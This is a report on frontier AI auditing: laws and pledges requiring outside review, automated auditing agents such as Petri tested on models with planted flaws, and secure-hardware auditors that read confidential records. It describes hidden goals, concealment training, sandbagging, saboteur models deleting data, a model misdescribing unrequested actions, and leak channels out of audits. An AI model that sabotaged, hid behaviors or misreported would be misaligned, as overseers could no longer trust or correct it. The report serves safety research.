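### The European Union's code

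The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers sign it because following it is a recognized way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter covers the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that sign must test these models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. The chapter requires outside evaluations, but not audits. Developers report the results for each model to the EU's AI Office, and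 the public may see only a summary.

The AI Act itself comes closer to requiring an audit. The European Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its enforcement powers date from August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers, and developers don't face a routine yearly inspection.

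### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

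The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditor will therefore start work about a month before the standards for the controls it is checking are due. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

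The pledge to hire "an auditor or evaluator" could cover very different work. Anthropic could argue that its arrangement with METR already counts, and another company could argue the same for three weeks of tests that a firm runs through an API. According to the published accounts, neither the accord nor the December dates require companies to give the auditor any particular access or to publish a result, and neither mentions automated tools. The board committee is the only named reader of the auditor's reports.

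### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Some developers have also promised outside review in their safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They gave G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, 90% for external review and Anthropic 75%, well above the frameworks' overall scores, which ranged from 8% to 35%.

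The scores measure what a document commits the company to do, not whether any review took place or was good. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised outside tests only where it judged that a launch warranted them and good tests were available. An auditor could easily check whether Anthropic's annual review had happened, but would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

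A promise like Anthropic's is no longer purely voluntary, because California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that includes an annual outside review in its framework and then skips it could be breaking the law. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Framework promises are therefore much more useful for catching a company that forgets or neglects a review than for holding a company to a review it no longer wants.

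### The dispute over mandatory audits

People who find the current duties too weak have two complaints. The first is that nobody checks whether developers comply. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification, California will probably enforce its law only in egregious cases. Illinois's SB 315 largely addresses this complaint. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification.

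The other complaint is that the promises may not be worth checking. ARI notes that SB 53 would let a company say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. An audit duty without minimum standards could make this worse by encouraging companies to write vaguer promises. Suppose one company promises that its filter will block 99% of test requests, and a rival promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both filters block 97%, the first company has violated its framework and may face a fine in Illinois, while the rival passes its audit.

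Schwab makes a similar argument about New York and proposes four kinds of assessment: whether the company follows its framework, whether its model tests are accurate, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether the framework is good enough. The first is the only one Illinois clearly requires. The FRONTIER Act would add the fourth for the largest companies, and its verifiers would probably need to do some of the second and third to judge safeguards. Schwab also wants a check before a company trains a very large model. None of these texts requires one.

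The opposite worry is that governments will write the wrong checks into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is generally sympathetic to outside assessment, warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. A law that required a particular test could keep companies paying for it years after it stopped being informative. Illinois avoids this by leaving the methods to "generally accepted auditing standards". But unless frontier AI auditors agree on such standards by 2028, the first auditors will have to decide for themselves what the phrase means.

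*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a middle position between acting too early, which may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. It supports laws like SB 53 that first produce evidence about risks, but adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The report also mentions recent incidents in which models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents make waiting harder to defend than it was in 2025.

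Cost is a weak objection to these duties, since they apply only to large companies. Brundage and colleagues guessed that a months-long audit would cost about $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold. But a thorough audit might cost more than the fine for skipping it, which is up to $1 million for a developer's first Illinois audit. Repeat violations carry fines of up to $3 million each, and skipping an audit would also be embarrassing, but a company with a lot to hide might accept the fines and the embarrassment. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million for a year without an auditor.

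People on both sides worry that companies will capture their auditors. If a company can choose its auditor and replace it next year, a strict auditor risks losing the client. Schwab compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning fees from it as a consultant. She also cites the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor that knows what result the company wants can still be swayed without such a clause in its contract.

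The FRONTIER Act has a stronger remedy. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified failed the federal standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company did not carry out. This would make leniency risky for the verifier as well as for the public. Government auditors would also report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers were. But the bill gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so victims could rarely sue a verifier for carelessness.

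No company has yet been audited under any of these laws, so neither side can point to results. On the texts alone, the critics who expect box-ticking have a good case against a duty that covers only compliance, but that case doesn't show that Illinois should have waited. A company that knows an outsider will read its launch records has a reason to keep them and to follow its own rules, which helps even if the rules are modest. Setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, as the federal bill would, is a better fix than dropping the audit.

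### The duties and pledges compared

| Instrument | Legal status, December 2026 | Who audits | Standard | Access guaranteed | Who sees the result | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law; reporting duty only | Nobody is required to | None for evaluators | None | Public, through the company's own summary | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; reporting duty only | Nobody is required to | None for evaluators | None | Public, through the company's own framework | Not applicable |
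| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law; annual audits from 2028 | Independent third party chosen by the company | One section of the act, including the company's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | Public and state officials, with redactions | Not mentioned; a lead auditor must sign |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in committee | Independent third party chosen by the company | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimums | Materials, records, staff and systems | Public and officials, with redactions | Not mentioned; a lead auditor must sign |
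| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | Bill in committee; largest developers only | Federally licensed organization chosen by the company | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Under Secretary in full; public with redactions | Allowed if part of the licensed plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code supporting a binding law | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Assessment of the model's serious risks | Enough to test the model | AI Office; public may get a summary | Not required |
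| White House accord | Voluntary; auditor due by December 31, 2026 | External auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | None specified | Committee of the company's board | Not mentioned |
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary to write; California enforces compliance by large developers | Varies; usually the company's choice | Usually the company's own commitments | Varies | Varies | Varies |

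## Automated auditors that test AI models

No law on frontier AI requires anyone to use auditing agents, but developers and governments already use them. Anthropic has used one such tool, Petri, as part of its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is also a major part of the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs to see whether models would sabotage AI research. These agents are good at holding hundreds of conversations and noticing odd behavior, but worse at recognizing which oddities matter. Some of their best results depended on a person reading what they had collected.

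### One investigation from start to finish

An auditing agent is a language model running in a loop. At each turn, the model reads its instructions and what it has found so far, then writes some reasoning or uses a tool, and a program returns the tool's result. Anthropic published the record of one investigation that ran for about 780 turns.

The agent was told in its instructions that researchers had deliberately given the target model a flaw. It had to find the root cause and every behavior that resulted. The agent could chat with the target, change the target's system prompt, write the opening words of its answers, search its training data and keep notes in a file.

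The auditor began by greeting the target and asking it ordinary questions. By turn 30, its hypothesis was that the target had a commercial bias caused by the reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. At turn 126, it searched the training data for the odd behaviors and found more than 175 matching passages and an invented study by "Thompson et al." Six turns later, it revised its hypothesis to say that the target had learned these behaviors from documents about fictional research.

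That was close to the truth, since the researchers had trained the target on invented documents describing about 50 biases. But the agent kept searching, and at turn 606 it found descriptions of at least 25 more behaviors. It then tested the target on subjects as remote as beekeeping and sewing, and finally concluded, with a stated confidence of 95%, that the target had absorbed coordinated false information about almost every area of human knowledge.

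The final report lists 139 behaviors. Some match biases the researchers had planted, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and avoiding suggestions to see a doctor. Others, such as giving several examples when one would do, are common in chat models and probably unrelated to the flaw. Someone would have to sort the list, and would have found the agent's notes from turn 132 more useful than its conclusion.

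Both breakthroughs came from searching the training data. An auditor limited to chatting with the target model might never have moved beyond the first hypothesis.

### The auditing game

This investigation was a round of an auditing game, in which one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, it can score the auditors, which is impossible in a real audit.

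Human teams played the auditing game before automated auditors did. The model they audited had a hidden goal of scoring well with the reward model, even where that made its answers worse. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this goal.

Anthropic then gave the same target to its investigator agent, which found the goal in 13% of runs under what the company calls realistic conditions. The agent tended to keep pursuing its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

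According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on Anthropic's full account, each run took three to eight hours, and the combining agent started from ten earlier reports. If ten runs each have a 13% chance of success and are independent, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time. So either the reports often included the right answer and the combining agent failed to pick it out, or the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

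People seem to do better than the agent, but four teams are too few to show by how much. Three of the four succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and score it. But the agent made some mistakes that people seldom make, such as losing track of a long investigation, and newer models may well make fewer of them.

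### Building tests and casting a wide net

Anthropic tried its other two agents on ten easier targets. The researchers had written the flaws into each target's system prompt instead of training them in.

The agent that builds behavioral tests receives a written description of one behavior, such as flattery. It plans a test, writes the code, runs it and analyzes the results. A test succeeds if it distinguishes a model with the behavior from one without it, and 88% of the agent's runs produced a successful test. According to Boyer's notes on Anthropic's account, the failures were mostly on three behaviors: self-promotion, deliberately poor research, and writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The tests also tended to have too many measures, too few samples and unrealistic prompts. The agent did worse when it received an example of a prompt that brought out the behavior,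 perhaps because it copied the example too closely.

This agent depends on a person to name the behavior it should test for. At the company with the cyberattack filter, it could build a test of whether the model helps with disguised attack requests, and the auditor could repeat that test after every update. It would not discover that the model also gives its maker's products better reviews, because nobody would have asked it to test for that.

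The red-teaming agent looks for problems that nobody has specified in advance. It worked from 255 short instructions, each with a different idea for provoking bad behavior, and made two attempts at each. Software then kept the 60 most concerning conversations. The agent found seven of the ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review many transcripts to learn which ones. It sometimes found a flaw by using the target's system prompt, where the researchers had described it, but a flaw that comes from training would not be described there.

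The investigator also tested these ten targets using only conversation. In 50 attempts at each, it never identified the target that deliberately did poor research or the one that wrote code to pass specific tests. Both failures are a concern for auditors. A model that deliberately does poor research might also deliberately do badly in a test for dangerous abilities, and the auditor would then report that it was safe.

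### Petri

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool based on this kind of red teaming. It uses one model as the auditor and another as a judge. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing what to investigate, for example whether the target would report wrongdoing at a company it works for. The auditor invents the company, writes its emails, and simulates the target's users and software tools. If the target tries to send a message to a regulator, the auditor makes up the reply.

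The auditor can normally also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). The judge then scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and a researcher reads the worst ones.

Anthropic's first demonstration used 111 seeds on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had built the tool, run the test and made the model that did best, so others had good reason to repeat the test. They could do so with only public API access.

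In the whistleblowing tests, some models tried to report their imaginary employer even when its offense was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They may have been following a familiar story more than weighing the harm. With an automated auditor, a researcher can change one detail of a scenario, such as the offense, and rerun it in minutes, which would take a human team much longer.

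Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. It used auditor models from two companies and judges from three, which reduces the risk that a judge skews the scores in favor of its own company's models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had requested and then misdescribing it. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the choice of seeds.

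Even comparisons between models can change with the auditor's settings. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare several ways of filtering a model's training data. With up to 30 turns per conversation, one filter made the model look slightly less concerning than no filter. With up to 10 turns, it made the model look slightly more concerning. The gaps were at most a few hundredths of a point on a ten-point scale, which is too small to rank models by, and the filter may have had no real effect.

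Because Petri's seeds are public, anyone can check a result, but a developer can also prepare for the test. Anthropic has had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. That is legitimate safety research, but a company could use the same approach to raise its score without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. An outside auditor should therefore write new seeds and keep them private.

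An auditor model that avoids harmful behavior can also weaken an audit. *ANCHOR* (2026) points out that existing auditor models, when asked to play a malicious user, either refuse or fail to bring out the target's harmful behavior, which makes the target look safer than it is. An auditor testing the cyberattack filter would need a model that will act as a determined attacker.

Much of the later work tries to make the scenarios more realistic, because a model may behave better than usual when a scenario looks like a test. Petri 2.0 has a checker that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. However, the more natural scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehavior so well that some targets missed them, and in those cases a low score partly reflects the missed opportunity. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the target with its real system prompt and the real software that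 surrounds it in use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor instead picks up a genuine transcript partway through and continues it for several turns.

Petri covers many behaviors, but none in much depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that examines one behavior closely, generating many scenarios and measuring how often the behavior appears and how severe it is. The tool's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own ratings, and Petri 3.0 includes the tool.

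### Which tools helped

The original auditing game had a single target, so a tool that worked on it might not have worked on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They planted 14 behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, by training a model on either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents about it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to admit the behavior. Models trained on the documents initially admitted their behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the stronger method cut this to about 2%.

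The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten suspected behaviors. The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if even one of the ten was right. All 56 targets had a planted flaw, so the main results don't show how often the agent would accuse a model that had none.

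| Extra tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat, with control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Sends plain text without the chat format, which the target continues | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Writes the opening words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
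| Any of these three without the helper | As above, but the agent writes every prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries and transcripts of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it had learned not to reveal its planted behavior. For example, when the agent had the model that favors Anthropic write a user's message, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different people and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

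The helper is a second model that writes a varied batch of prompts and returns all the answers at once. It made so much difference because the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

White-box tools, which look inside the target model, gave mixed results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, raised the detection of one behavior, hostility to AI regulation, from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Prefilling with a helper detected it in 15 of 16. On the targets that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training against admitting faults, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Honesty steering made audits worse because it led targets to admit to faults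 they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2025 finding that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were the key to winning its auditing game. The agents, targets and tools all differed, so both results may be right. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is closer to the later result. It reports that activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, have given investigating agents no clear gains.

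Agents often failed even when they had the evidence. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs the agent used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri. One target grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The summaries described this, but agents took it for ordinary flattery and missed the planted behavior. Better tools won't fix this until agents get better at interpreting the results.

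### Use in published assessments

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. The system card for Claude 4 included behaviors that the red-teaming agent had found. In one, which nobody had planted in the model, long conversations drifted toward ecstatic spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic also adapted its agents for a 2025 exercise in which it and OpenAI assessed each other's models.

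The AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the institute's later sabotage tests give the target model a fabricated record in which it has already begun sabotaging a project, then check whether it continues. Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. This makes the tool more independent, but a developer that runs it on its own model for a system card is still doing an internal review.

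Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much Anthropic's pre-deployment audits would catch. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and compared them with two versions without this training. As it would before a real launch, an internal version of Petri held about 2,100 conversations based on about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how many were.

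Bowman judged all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including their statements that they intended sabotage, and had almost always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. But it left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report, possibly because all five models also misbehaved erratically in many other ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

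The agent would have caught all three on its own if they had been compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better than any of the five. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Even so, the game suggests a simple improvement to any published audit that relies on an agent, which is to include the worst transcripts along with the averages.

### The access each result needed

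Some of these methods are open to anyone with an API account. Others would need the kind of arrangement that METR has at Anthropic.

| Work | Access it depended on | Would an outside auditor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, hidden-goal game | Training data and the model's internal activity | Only if the company grants deep access |
| Builder of behavioral tests | Conversation with the target | Yes, through an API |
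| Red-teaming agent | Conversation, control of the system prompt and of the opening words of answers | Mostly; some APIs do not allow the last of these |
| Petri's 2025 comparison of 14 models | Public APIs | Yes |
| AuditBench's best tools | Control of the chat format and of the opening words of answers | Not through an ordinary chat product, but a company could provide it |
| Saboteur game | Internal version of Petri, the targets' reasoning text, and targets with inside knowledge of Anthropic | Probably only when working inside the company |

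Training data is the hardest thing for an outsider to get, and the investigator's success in 2025 depended on having it. Agents have since solved the same game without the data by using tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, but an auditor still needs white-box access to use these tools.

An outsider may also not know how the company uses its models. The saboteurs in Anthropic's game mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to the company. To catch a model like that, an agent has to invent tasks that look like the company's work, and an auditor who has never seen that work can't easily tell whether the tasks are realistic.

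AuditBench's results suggest that an auditor who wants to run an agent should ask for control of the chat format before asking for the weights. Control of the chat format worked better than access to the weights, and it puts fewer of the company's secrets at risk. But it won't be enough to find every flaw. In a separate game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, human teams with only black-box access could not identify sandbagging models.

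### Planted flaws and flaws that arise in training

All of the success rates above come from tests with planted flaws, because researchers can only score an auditor when they know the right answer. Real flaws may be harder to find. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, planting a behavior with a short round of training changes a small part of the model in ways researchers can often read. A flaw that develops gradually over months of training may be spread more widely and leave no such trace.

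How a behavior is planted in a target also makes a large difference to the agent's success rate. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on AuditBench's easiest group of targets and 22.2% on its hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a real flaw, or therefore which success rate an auditor should expect.

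*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear, for the same reason, whether a tool's benefit on planted flaws will carry over to natural ones. Researchers are trying to make planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in medical models trained to have planted flaws, measures of realism correlated with audit results, but it did not establish that realism caused the differences in those results.

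The game is also easier than a real audit because players usually know that the model has a flaw. A model in a real audit may have no flaws or thirty small ones, and nobody tells the agent when to stop. An agent like the one that listed 139 behaviors would probably produce a long list for an ordinary model too.

Artificial targets can also be harder than real ones, as the erratic behavior in the saboteur game showed. So the published rates could be too high or too low.

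A little direct evidence comes from real models. The red-teaming agent found the "spiritual bliss" state. According to Boyer's notes on Anthropic's account, the investigator found that production models would generate harmful content, but missed subtler behaviors such as blackmail and taking too much initiative.

Further evidence from real faults would be more useful than another set of planted flaws. Developers sometimes discover a fault in a model months after its release. If they kept a copy of the original model, an auditor could run an agent on it, without telling the agent about the fault, to see whether it would have found the fault in time.

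## Automated auditors that read confidential company records

An auditor who reran an agent on an old model could learn whether testing could have found a fault before release, but not whether the company's staff had already noticed the fault and launched anyway. That answer is in test logs and internal messages, which companies hesitate to show outsiders. Automated auditors that read records in secure hardware are meant to find the answer without showing the records to anyone outside the company.

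### Computing on secrets without sharing them

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The methods that solve it, called secure multi-party computation, let several parties compute a result from their private data while each learns only the result.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, explain the usual two-party method with two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company lists a 1 for every age group it targets and a 0 for every other. A circuit, which is a series of simple logical steps, compares the two lists and counts the age groups marked 1 on both. The first company replaces every 0 and 1 in the circuit with a random code and encrypts the table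 of results for each step. The second company gets the codes for its own list through an exchange that doesn't reveal that list to the first company. It then works through the circuit, and at each step can decrypt only the line of the table that matches its codes. It ends up with an encrypted total, and the first company supplies the key.

In principle this works for any calculation, but the amount of work grows with the size of the circuit, and somebody has to specify the question exactly. Nobody knows how to write "did managers waive the release rule?" as a short series of logical steps. The parties could instead turn a whole language model into a circuit, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of five to eight minutes per token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, for a model with only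 7 billion parameters. At five minutes per token, answering one question with 200 tokens of reasoning would take almost 17 hours.

### A model as the trusted third party

Without cryptography, the two sides would look for a person they both trust. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue that a capable AI model can take that person's place.

In one example, a regulator wants to check a company's promise that it stores customer data safely. The regulator and the company agree on a model, a prompt, what the model may read and what it may output. The model reads the company's code and can output only YES or NO.

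The model has to meet three conditions. It must retain nothing between uses, so one party's data can't appear in a later answer. The two sides must be able to control what goes in and out and verify that these controls work. The model must be good enough at the task and behave as both sides expect. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three conditions only partly achievable.

Automated auditors can answer questions asked in ordinary language, but they lack the mathematical guarantees of cryptography. They are a poor choice for questions that an exact method can answer. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether the points of a network were colored so that no two connected points had the same color. It was right 35% of the time and recognized 14% of the correct colorings. It did better at writing code to do the check. Newer models would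 probably score much higher, but an auditor should still use code for anything that code can decide.

### What the hardware guarantees

Usually, at least one side does not control the computer that runs the model, so that side needs some assurance that the right program is running and that nobody is looking inside. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides this assurance (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

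The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Every time a TEE starts, the chip creates a new key, uses it to encrypt whatever the TEE holds in the computer's main memory, and destroys it when the TEE stops.

For the attestation, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the other side just chose, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The other side then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. To know which hashes to expect, it needs source code that produces an identical program every time someone builds it. Otherwise the hashes show only that some fixed program is running.

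An attestation also doesn't show that the program is safe to use. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that software in a TEE can send all its data to another server without breaking the hardware's encryption. Both sides, or experts they trust, have to read the program first.

### The auditor in a box, step by step

The 2026 "auditor in a box" prototype combines a TEE with an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The company with the cyberattack filter could use it for a weekly check of its 99% release rule, which would work like this:

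1. The company and the auditor write a plan and both sign it. The plan lists the records that go in, here the launch register, the filter's test results and the launch team's messages. It also lists every processing step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either code, which both sides approve word for word, or a prompt for a named open model.
2. The TEE starts, and the hardware attests the program. Both sides compare the attestation with the published code before sending anything.
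3. The company encrypts the week's records with a key that the TEE has published. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt them.
4. The program checks the auditor's question against the signed plan. If the auditor has submitted a question about training methods instead, the program rejects it.
5. The open model reads the messages and identifies any that describe a launch. Code then looks up the date and score of the filter test for each launch.
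6. A filter, which is also ordinary code, checks the output. If it is "yes", meaning that a launch broke the rule, or "no", both sides receive it. The filter blocks anything else.

The last step, the filter, is the main protection for the company's secrets. If the model malfunctioned and tried to print the whole message archive, the filter would block the output. The filter can also be short enough to check very thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, to give people confidence in AI systems that analyze sensitive documents, and a filter like this would be a good first program to verify.

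In the designers' demonstration, an AI company asks the questions instead of supplying the records. A user uploads some of her chat messages, and the company may ask only what share of them are about work. The program releases total counts and no text. This uses the same system as an audit of a company would, but the task is much easier than working out from a team's messages whether managers broke a rule.

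### How much the answers can reveal

An answer with *n* possible values reveals at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A yes-or-no answer therefore reveals at most one bit, and one such answer a week reveals at most 52 bits a year, however many records the model has read.

Appeals and extra answers raise the limit. If the company can appeal a "yes" once, each week has three possible outcomes: no alarm, an alarm that stands, or an alarm withdrawn on appeal. If it can appeal up to three times and the auditor sees each result, there are five. *Agentic Witnessing*, a similar design, allows four answers (true, false, unsure and error) and about 40 questions per session.

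| Arrangement | Maximum each week | Maximum each year |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 52 bits |
| One yes-or-no answer, with one appeal | 1.58 bits | 82 bits |
| One yes-or-no answer, with up to three appeals | 2.32 bits | 121 bits |
| One answer with four possible values | 2 bits | 104 bits |
| A session of 40 questions with four possible answers | 80 bits | 4,160 bits |

The last row is enough for about 520 characters of plain text, or a short paragraph. "Agentic Witnessing" argues that a limit of 80 bits per session makes it infeasible to extract something like a 256-bit encryption key. That is true of one session, but four sessions would allow 320 bits, so a useful limit has to cover all sessions together.

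The prototype's appeals process has a larger leak. After each successful appeal, a model inside the TEE writes a summary of a few words for a public log, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 50 bits, almost as much as a year of weekly answers. The designers could cut this to at most three bits by having the model choose from a fixed list of eight reasons.

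These figures are upper limits. If the question never changes and the answer is "yes" in only 2% of weeks, a year of answers carries about 7 bits on average. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much a secret matters. A single "yes" could reveal that a company's most important new model had failed its safety test. An auditor who could choose a new question each week could narrow down a secret quickly. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which is enough to find a training budget of up to about $1 billion to the nearest million. The program therefore has to check each question against the plan.

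The limit also assumes that information leaves only through the agreed answer. For instance, if the model takes longer to write a longer answer, the delay reveals something about the records. Duddu and He make their models always write the same number of tokens. "Agentic Witnessing" suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, but its prototype does not include one.

Auditors would often prefer an explanation to a one-bit answer, but free text is much harder to control. Duddu and He ran three open models in a TEE and tried to extract names, dates and other protected details from documents with hostile questions. Without further protection, the models revealed protected details in 59% to 100% of their answers. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This cut the rate to between 1% and 3%.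 At 2%, an auditor who asked one hostile question a week would get about one leak a year. The true rate could be higher, because the test counted only details that a standard privacy tool had recognized. A tool that looks for names and phone numbers would miss a secret training method.

Reading more records takes more computing time, although it doesn't raise the limit on what the answers reveal. In one of Duddu and He's tests, the model took about two to three seconds per record to read every record in a fixed order, so that an observer couldn't tell which ones were relevant. At two seconds each, one processor would need about 30 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned after its cybersecurity incidents, and 1,000 processors would need 11 days. For a weekly check, code would first have to select a much smaller set of transcripts.

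### Agreeing on a question

The company and the auditor would negotiate the plan like a contract, with one side writing a draft and the other editing it. The question "Did the company follow its release rule?" is too vague to sign off on because, for example, the auditor might count a trial with ten customers as a release when the company does not.

The two sides could settle this by testing the draft on invented records. One set might describe a launch with a test score of 98.7%, another might describe a launch that managers postponed, and a third might describe a test that took place the day after release. If either side thinks the model's answer is wrong, the two sides change the prompt or the definition of a launch. The prototype includes some tools for drafting plans, but its designers say it needs a better interface for this.

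An outsider may also not know which questions are worth asking. The designers suggest that an evaluator who already works inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, could find good questions and turn them into weekly checks. The evaluator would return periodically to look for new questions and to see whether each check was still connected to the company's real systems. Making sure the company has supplied every relevant record is a separate problem.

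### Appealing a false alarm

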